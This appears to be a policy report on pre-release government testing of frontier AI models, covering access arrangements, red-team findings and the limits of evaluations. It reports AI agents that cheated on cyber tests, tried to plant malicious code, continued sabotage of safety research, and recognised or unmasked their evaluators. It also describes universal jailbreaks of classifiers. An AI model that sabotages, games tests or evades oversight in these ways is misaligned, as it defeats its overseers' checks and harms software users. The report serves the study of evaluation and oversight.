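On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the most detailed public text on American government access to unreleased models. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to those models.

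The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are covered. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The order does not name the US centre, and the centre's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in setting up the process. The centre is therefore no longer the only route for a developer who might submit a model to the government.

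Suppose a developer suspects that a model it is training is unusually good at hacking. Under the order's plan, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the government says yes, the developer can give it access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. Partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so they might include a bank or a power company that would use the model to find security weaknesses in its own systems.

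Each of these steps depends on the developer. The order lists what developers "would be able to" do, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government access for a single afternoon. They are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come long before the public release. If partners get the model two months before the public, the government could get it up to three months before the public.

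The trigger is also unusual because it is secret. Any state can look up the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, but the threshold for AI models is classified, so a developer has to ask the government about its model or rely on whatever assessments the agencies choose to share. A developer that does not want its model designated can choose not to tell the government about it, because the order gives officials no means of examining an unreleased model that nobody has shown them.

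The government has decent reasons to classify the tests. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn something too. Developers might also be tempted to aim just below a published threshold. But these reasons apply less well to the rules for deciding who is tested and when. Under nuclear safeguards, such rules are public while commercial secrets stay protected.

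The order covers only models that meet a threshold for cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The US centre could still examine that model under its own agreement if the developer offered it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the design for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also notes that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard independently. It accepts that this would take more time and money, but argues that these centres already have the staff and secure facilities. An independent assessor would probably make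 the designations more reliable, but would not help with a model that the developer never submitted.

### The August framework

A White House official said publicly that the departments had finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, and described talks on the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government invites developers to take part in the tests, which concern hacking ability.

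The White House did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials would not say who else had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

In early September, more than 25 organisations from the American left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the text of the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown the framework to selected technology companies in August but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that secrecy helps the largest developers, who know the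 rules while their competitors have to guess.

Without the text, an allied government cannot tell whether a developer that skipped a test broke a rule, used an exception or had nothing to submit.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists noted that "covered frontier model" still had no public definition.

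Company leaders signed another voluntary text at the White House in September. They committed to internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). The accord is not legally binding either. None of the published American texts, from the 2023 commitments to this accord, requires a developer to give a particular model to a government before release.

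### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. In August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. TIME, which covered the exchange, reported that Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

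Google's answer and TIME's report can both be true, because the institute may have tested the model thoroughly in April, when millions of people could already use it. Someone who read only the company's statement might easily have assumed that the test came before the release.

It is less clear that Google broke a promise. At Seoul it agreed to explain how, if at all, governments take part in its risk assessments, but it did not agree to wait for governments before releasing a model. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on transparency, because the public could use a powerful model for weeks before Google published its account of the risks. Google could reply that an experimental release was not a full release. None of the pledges specifies whether "release" means the day outsiders can first use a model or the day its developer declares it finished. WANO avoids this problem by tying its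 review of a new reactor to a physical event, the loading of fuel.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access to it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which followed a Financial Times report. Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, relaxed some of its protections and offered it only to approved partners.

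In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical". So the institute was evidently able to handle a model with dangerous hacking skills, and at least one American developer was willing to supply it.

Anthropic's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

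This gap was worse for the institute than the one over Gemini, because British testers could use Gemini like any other customer once Google had released it. Only a group of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the institute could not buy access.

Commentators disagreed about whom to blame. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner who wants compulsory testing, blamed the voluntary system, saying that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech had damaged its standing in Washington. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected these reactions, all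 of which predate Politico's more specific explanation.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official quoted in the report said the administration wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. Explaining the policy, the official said "Because they're American companies", and added that it had applied to every new frontier model.

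Politico based its story on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Stan noted. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions. The request very probably happened, since officials of both governments gave compatible accounts, but its exact wording and date are still unknown.

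The missing date makes it hard to connect the request with Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. That may be correct, and it fits Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government. But the launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Anthropic has not publicly given this as its reason.

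The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing the model. If they had not, the policy had exceptions or was newer than the official suggested.

The security argument has some force. If a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, the first government to use it gets a head start on repairing them, and each additional copy is another that a spy could steal. The security argument is a weaker reason to exclude the UK institute specifically. A few British testers working under a confidentiality agreement are a much smaller risk than the commercial partners who got Mythos 5.1 at launch, and the flaws the testers found could be in American systems too.

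The request also fits Executive Order 14409, which allows the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. If officials regard the UK institute as one of these partners, it would get access after the US government under this framework. Outsiders can't check whether officials do, because the criteria for partners are unpublished.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising the report, wrote that the UK institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it privately. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, attributed the news to the Telegraph alone. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters. The evidence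 for the reversal was therefore weaker than the evidence for the original request, although several outlets repeated the news.

Butcher's summary is that Britain has its access back, while the Reuters summary is only that American developers "can" give Britain early access without going against the administration. Developers don't have to share anything just because the administration has dropped its objection, so after the reversal the UK institute would again depend on each company's decision.

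A request from the White House is not a legal order, so a developer could in theory refuse it. But Anthropic had reason to be careful. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that an export directive in June had led the company to suspend access for all its customers. Developers also want government contracts and good relations with regulators. A home government can therefore probably stop a foreign test just by asking.

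Governments also decide whether to invite OSART missions. But the IAEA keeps nationals of the host country off the team, while the White House wanted American testers to examine American models first. The public can also count how many missions each country has hosted, but when the UK institute does not test a model, an outsider may not know whether the developer declined, the US government objected or the institute was busy. The missing test would mean something different in each case.

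### Models that need no invitation

A developer's consent matters much less once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model on their own machines. In September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using weights that anyone could download. In July 2026 the British and American institutes together tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights were also available to download.

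The testers in these cases could choose their own tools, spend as long as they liked and publish without negotiating with the developer. They could also retrain a copy of the model to stop it refusing requests, which requires the developer's help if the model is closed. In this respect, the US centre had more freedom with a Chinese competitor's models than the UK institute had with models from an ally.

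Testers get the weights only when everyone else does, though, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testers also cannot learn anything from published weights about a stronger model that the company has not released. Their access still depends on the developer's decision to publish. If DeepSeek or Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the US centre would need an invitation from a Chinese company, and Beijing could object just as Washington did.

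### Who starts the examination?

The developer of an unreleased American model starts the examination by offering the model to a government. Five companies are expected to do so under their agreements with the US centre, and Executive Order 14409 gives them a second way to do it. The UK institute needs the same offer, and events in September 2026 showed that it may also need the US government not to object. An institute can begin on its own initiative only after a model has been released with published weights.

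The American arrangement is closest to an OSART mission. WANO's members, by contrast, have accepted an obligation to host reviews, and a state under comprehensive nuclear safeguards has agreed to inspections in advance. The US centre has not published its memoranda. If they require a developer to submit every major model, the arrangement is closer to WANO's, in which the duty comes from voluntary membership.

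## What developers let the institutes examine

An OSART team has three weeks at a power station and gets an information package beforehand. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. How much testers can learn in a week depends on the other access terms, such as whether they can switch off the model's protections or train it further.

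### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester gives the model questions or tasks and reads its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or permission to train it further on the tester's own examples. With white-box access, the tester can examine and alter everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

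Developers also decide how much to tell testers about the model and how long the test may last. Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information supplied | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
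| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A model whose release depends on the test result |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published it in May 2026, and Google supported the project. It is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The framework concerns private evaluators and independent researchers, but government testers need much the same permissions.

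The two papers don't agree on what the levels contain. Charnock and colleagues put the model's written reasoning and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put the raw reasoning and the system prompt in AL2. If a system card reported a government test at AL1, a reader wouldn't know whether the testers had seen the reasoning or the system prompt. Listing the testers' permissions would be clearer.

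### What each permission adds

The number of testing days and the daily query limit determine how rare a failure testers can expect to see. If a developer allows 1,000 questions a day, testers can ask 5,000 in five working days. That gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the model fails about once in 1,700 independent attempts. With twenty working days, they would have the same chance of seeing a failure that happens about once in 6,700 attempts.

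Extra days matter even more for work that takes thought. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. A short test that finds a dangerous capability is still good evidence, but testers who find nothing may just have run out of time.

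The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. The 30-day maximum in President Trump's June 2026 order is slightly longer than that minimum.

Testers also need to know whether they have an early or a final version. Testing an early version gives the developer time to act on the findings, but only testing the final version shows what customers will get.

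Testers need a model's protections off to evaluate its capabilities, but on for red-team tests. If an attack fails against the complete system, testers also need to switch off one layer at a time to learn whether several layers would have stopped it or only one. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its protections off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The results are therefore evidence about the model's abilities, not about what a customer could persuade the released product to do.

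Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can show testers the raw text, a summary or nothing. The raw text can help testers tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't do a task or because it refused or held back. It may also reveal evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised it might be under test. But access to the raw text may be becoming less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

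Some grey-box testers can see log-probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of these, or in logarithms the sum:

log P(phrase) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

Log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short test or a tight query limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its reply to a dangerous request with a particular phrase of agreement. A tester who can only read replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once. If the developer supplies log-probabilities for any phrase the tester chooses, the tester can calculate the chance from a single query. This isn't a complete measure of how dangerous the model is, because the model could agree in other words, or agree and then give a useless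 answer.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. It can bring out abilities that the model's earlier training taught it not to show, so testers who use it can better estimate the most the model could do. Testers who can't fine-tune a model may underestimate what someone could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

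Testers with access to the weights and activations could look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They would also have a better chance of finding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, because a tester who never uses the trigger sees a normal model. Researchers have found white-box methods useful on models with published weights. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information from before January 2026.

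Information about training helps testers decide what to look for and how to read the results. For example, if a model does badly on questions about viruses and the developer says it removed most virology papers from the training data, the model probably lacks the knowledge. Without that information, the testers may suspect that they asked the questions badly. A developer can also share its own test results, in more or less detail. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. This was useful, but METR had to trust that it was true.

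Testers can fix problems faster when they can contact the developer's staff. Without that contact, they might mistake a faulty connection or a badly configured tool for a weak model. They still need to design their own tests, or they are likely to miss the same things as the developer.

Classified facilities matter when the test questions are secret. In an ordinary office, a weapons expert can check whether a model can provide published information, but not whether it can supply a step that governments keep secret. According to NIST, the US centre's agreements support testing in classified facilities, and specialists from across government give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST doesn't explain in its announcement whether developers install a copy of the model in the facility or let officials connect to it from there. A copy on government computers would give the testers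 much more control, but the developer would have to worry about the security of another copy of the weights.

### Why developers limit access

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its protections. Theft of the weights is the most obvious of seven categories of risk that Hurel and colleagues identify. Others include reconstruction of a model's capabilities without stealing it, theft of a tester's login, and access that continues after the test ends.

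Trade secrets can leak even if the weights never leave the developer. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, so giving testers access to them makes tests more precise but also exposes information about the model. Testers who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A description of a model's protections and their known weaknesses would be very useful to someone trying to get past them. Testing also takes staff time and can delay a release, which is probably an important reason for limiting it.

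Deep access can also cause damage outside the company. For its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5, the UK institute turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber protections. During the tests, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

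Most of the proposed remedies come from ordinary computer security or from audits in other industries. Testers can use the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Their accounts can expire automatically and include only the permissions each person needs. The developer can log everything they do and require confidentiality agreements. Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Trump's June order similarly invites early access subject to protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

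Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could offer grey-box access today with little danger. This is convincing because developers have already given outsiders most of its elements at some point, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. The case for white-box access is weaker until someone tries it on a closed model. Privacy-preserving tools may eventually help. A secure enclave, for example, lets testers and developers combine confidential information in a protected computing environment without showing it to each other, but current versions need everyone to be online at the same time.

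The simplest way to protect commercial secrets is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. This makes the tests less reassuring, because the developer runs the model during testing and may also be able to see the testers' questions. IAEA inspectors also protect commercial secrets, but they bring their own instruments.

### The 2025 work on model protections

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the British and American institutes had tested their protections. These are the most detailed public accounts of what developers have let the two governments examine. The UK institute (AISI) published only a short note, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It confirmed that both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their protections, and referred readers to the companies' websites for the rest.

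The UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the protections, versions of the models with some refusals removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as monitors. OpenAI switched off particular protections so the testers could test others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

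Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, the programs that watch for harmful exchanges. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company also provided models with protection ranging from none to full, along with design documents and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could see the score a classifier gave each attempt to get past it, so they knew when they were getting closer. At critical times, the teams were in contact every day.

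Neither company mentions giving the institutes a model's weights, activations or training data. The deepest government access on public record therefore covered the defences around the models far more than the models' internals.

The testers found that Anthropic's classifiers could miss disguised harmful requests, and they developed universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of these problems and improved its detection of others. It restructured its protections because one jailbreak exposed a general weakness that a patch would not have fixed. Anthropic wrote that it was using the most recent jailbreak to improve its protections, but it didn't say whether it had fixed the problem.

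The UK institute's work at OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed its software, enforced its policies more strictly and trained its classifiers further. It also corrected settings that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

The US centre separately found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but later combined them with another type of weakness to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

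The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed it after release. Early access helped the team learn how the system worked, and continuing the work let it return to flaws it had first dismissed. If testing had ended on release day, the team could easily have recorded these flaws as harmless or missed them. OpenAI concluded that a continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before release.

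The testers' privileges affect what their results mean. A real attacker can't read the monitor's reasoning, and may lose an account after a few suspicious requests. If testers find a jailbreak with these advantages, that doesn't show an ordinary criminal could have found it, but if they fail to find one, the result is more reassuring. Towards the end of the work with OpenAI, the UK testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before they found one. This seems reasonable for an attacker with one account, though someone with hundreds might do better.

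### Whether the tested model is the released one

Developers often keep working on a model while the institutes test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the test results no longer describe the final version. Testing in the last few days would give results closer to the final version but leave little time to fix any problems.

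A successful test can widen the gap between the version tested and the version released, because the developer changes the system in response to the findings. The UK institute and OpenAI dealt with this by testing repeatedly. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. Even then, the public needs to know whether anyone tested the final version.

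Two products that share a model can also need separate tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same underlying model, as Ticong notes, but Fable blocks some work that Mythos allows vetted researchers to do. If the weights are identical, a capability evaluation of one should largely apply to the other, but a red-team test of Fable's protections would reveal very little about Mythos.

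Testers who connect to a model on the developer's servers normally can't verify which weights are producing the answers. The developer could swap in a weaker model, though it would risk its reputation and its relationship with the government. A mismatch is much more likely to come from an honest mistake or a late update. Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove which version it is running. Until then, an institute can repeat some of its tests as an ordinary customer after release and look for large differences. That would work poorly for a model like Mythos 5.1, which British testers couldn't buy.

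Readers of the institutes' reports sometimes can't tell which product a result describes. The newest model in the UK institute's December 2026 results has only a codename, DERWENT, and 凤凰网 reported that the institute did not disclose who made it. Confidentiality may have been a condition of testing the model or of publishing the result, but a customer can't use that result to choose a product.

This problem is simpler for nuclear inspectors, because an intact seal is good evidence that a container still holds the same plutonium. WANO's reviewers don't need a seal, since the reactor they visit is clearly the one that will start up a month or two later.

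### Models that nobody submitted

The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Nobody has published how many models the developers trained in that period, so the 30 could be nearly all the important ones or a small fraction of them. The US centre's count of its own evaluations has the same limitation.

Outsiders can't reliably count the refusals either. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month. Stan, writing the same day, named only Mythos 5.1. Either there was a second model, or Kelly counted the same decision twice.

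The American framework is no easier to check. In August 2026 a senior official said that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

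Models used only inside a company are the hardest to account for. A developer might use one for months to write software or help build its successor. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could behave unsafely on the company's network. But Trump's order ties its 30-day period to a model's release to trusted partners, so the period never begins for a model that stays inside the company.

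The US centre has tested some unreleased models, and its unpublished agreements may require developers to submit internal ones. But the centre may not know what other models developers have.

Nuclear safeguards begin with a state's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors can then look for anything the state left out, and the Additional Protocol gives them wider access where it applies. Even the United States and the United Kingdom let the IAEA choose which facilities to inspect from a list. In AI testing, the developer chooses which models the institutes examine, and no published agreement requires it to list the models it has trained or is using.

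This also affects what counts as cheating. A state that hides plutonium from inspectors breaks its agreement, and other governments can hold it to account if they find out, whereas a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself breaks no published rule. If developers had to declare every model above a certain size, one that left a model off the list would be making a false statement, which an employee could expose or an investigator could check against the company's purchases of chips and electricity.

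## What the tests have found and how reliable they are

Even a complete list of a developer's models would help outsiders only if the tests of those models were reliable. The British and American institutes published their first joint results in late 2024 and have since learned a lot about what such results can fail to show.

### The joint tests of 2024

The AI Security Institute dates the joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November 2024 and the one on OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covered the model's protections. The testers compared the upgraded Claude with its earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude.

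On 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers measured a success rate of 32.5% for Claude and 35% for the best comparison model. A month later, o1 solved 45%, and the best comparison model again solved 35%. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude was one challenge behind and o1 was four ahead. A one-challenge gap is too small to show a difference in ability, and even four is only weak evidence of one. The cryptography results were more informative, because o1 solved three challenges that no comparison model had solved.

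In the American software test, an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools) tried to make a machine-learning system better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best human result. Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in protections in most cases.

The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The 45% result therefore depended partly on how well the testers had worked around these problems.

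The UK institute, AISI, had already acknowledged such problems in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), where it judged the science too young for outside tests to certify that a model was safe. It described three levels of testing. Light automated tests take a few days to run but give low confidence. Standard tests take one to two weeks and include some manual work. The deepest tests take several weeks, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants. A worrying result at one level would trigger the next. This saves effort but relies on the light tests not missing anything important, which the institute listed as an open question.

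### Results from 2026

By 2026 the UK institute was testing whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range has 32 steps and ends with the attacker in control of a company's network. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

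The institute then built harder ranges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had soon beaten the most difficult one. When a model completes the hardest test available, its score shows only the minimum it can do.

The ranges used in April had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The result is good evidence that a model can take over a weakly defended network without help, but it doesn't show whether the network of a bank with a competent security team would withstand such an attack.

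Testers have to read an agent's transcript, the record of what it wrote and did, before they can trust a successful score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, for instance, the scoring software may record a successful attack that never took place.

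The institute also tests alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no sabotage.

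A second round in April 2026 found no unprompted sabotage either. This time the testers also gave models a sabotage attempt already under way, to see whether they would continue it. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The 7% is more useful than the zeros because it shows that Mythos Preview will continue sabotage in at least some circumstances. As the institute acknowledged after the first round, a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, and the tests might not catch that.

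### Why a failed attempt proves less than a successful one

Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can carry out that kind of attack under those conditions, as long as it didn't cheat. Ten failures would have been reassuring only if they came from a lack of skill. The model might instead have refused, run out of tokens, misunderstood a badly worded task or held back deliberately.

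Testers call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation". They reword instructions, train the model further, break its protections and build software around it that supplies tools or lets it retry. In 2024 the UK institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. It had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was a poor guide to the others.

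A rough way to write down what a test measures is

observed score = best achievable score − elicitation shortfall + false successes ± sampling error.

Sampling error is the easiest error to reduce, because testers can run more attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Thirty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. But if the instructions are poor, even a thousand attempts will only show more precisely how the model performs with poor instructions. Reading transcripts helps testers catch false successes. To reduce the elicitation shortfall, testers can only keep trying new methods, and they never know how much of the model's ability they have yet to find.

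### Computing budgets

Each token that a model reads or writes uses computing time, so testers limit how many an agent may use before they record a failure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that these limits distort the results. It found that higher limits changed how capable the models looked, the difficulty of the tasks they solved, and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Tests with low limits could lead developers and officials to underestimate a model when they decide whether to release it. Anyone using an estimate of a model's cyber risk should take into account the token limit used in the test, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

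The institute's earlier study of seven models on two ranges indicates the size of the effect. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps at that budget.

In that study, performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and showed no sign of levelling off. For Opus 4.6 this gives approximately

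average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6 × log₁₀(budget ÷ 10 million tokens).

This is speculative, but if the relationship held for another tenfold increase in tokens, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 with 100 million and was still improving at that point. An attacker who paid to run an older model for longer might therefore do about as well as one with the latest model and a smaller budget, and wouldn't need any special skill to do so.

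The institute conceded in its briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testers who have a week and a fixed amount of computing can do many short runs, which give a precise estimate of something that matters little, or a few long runs, which give a rough estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do. The long runs are probably the better choice before a release decision. The institute has also published a tool that stops testing a task once the estimate is stable and uses the computing on tasks where it is still uncertain.

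### Evaluation awareness

Test environments contain many clues that a model can use to recognise them. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, the institute reported.

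A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues found that the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell test scenarios from real use when the testers asked directly. Counting only unprompted remarks is therefore likely to underestimate how often models recognise tests.

Even if a model considered in 96% of its test runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, that rate would need careful interpretation.

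If a model suspected a test in 96% of alignment tests, the importance of that figure would depend on how often it had the same suspicion during real work. If it did so 95% of the time, the suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use, and the model couldn't rely on it to behave well only when watched, whereas a rate of 1% would make the suspicion a very good test detector. The figure from alignment tests wouldn't tell us the rate in ordinary conversations. It also wouldn't show that the model was certain, or that it behaved better because of the suspicion. Nor would the suspicion be a sign of bad intent, since it would be correct.

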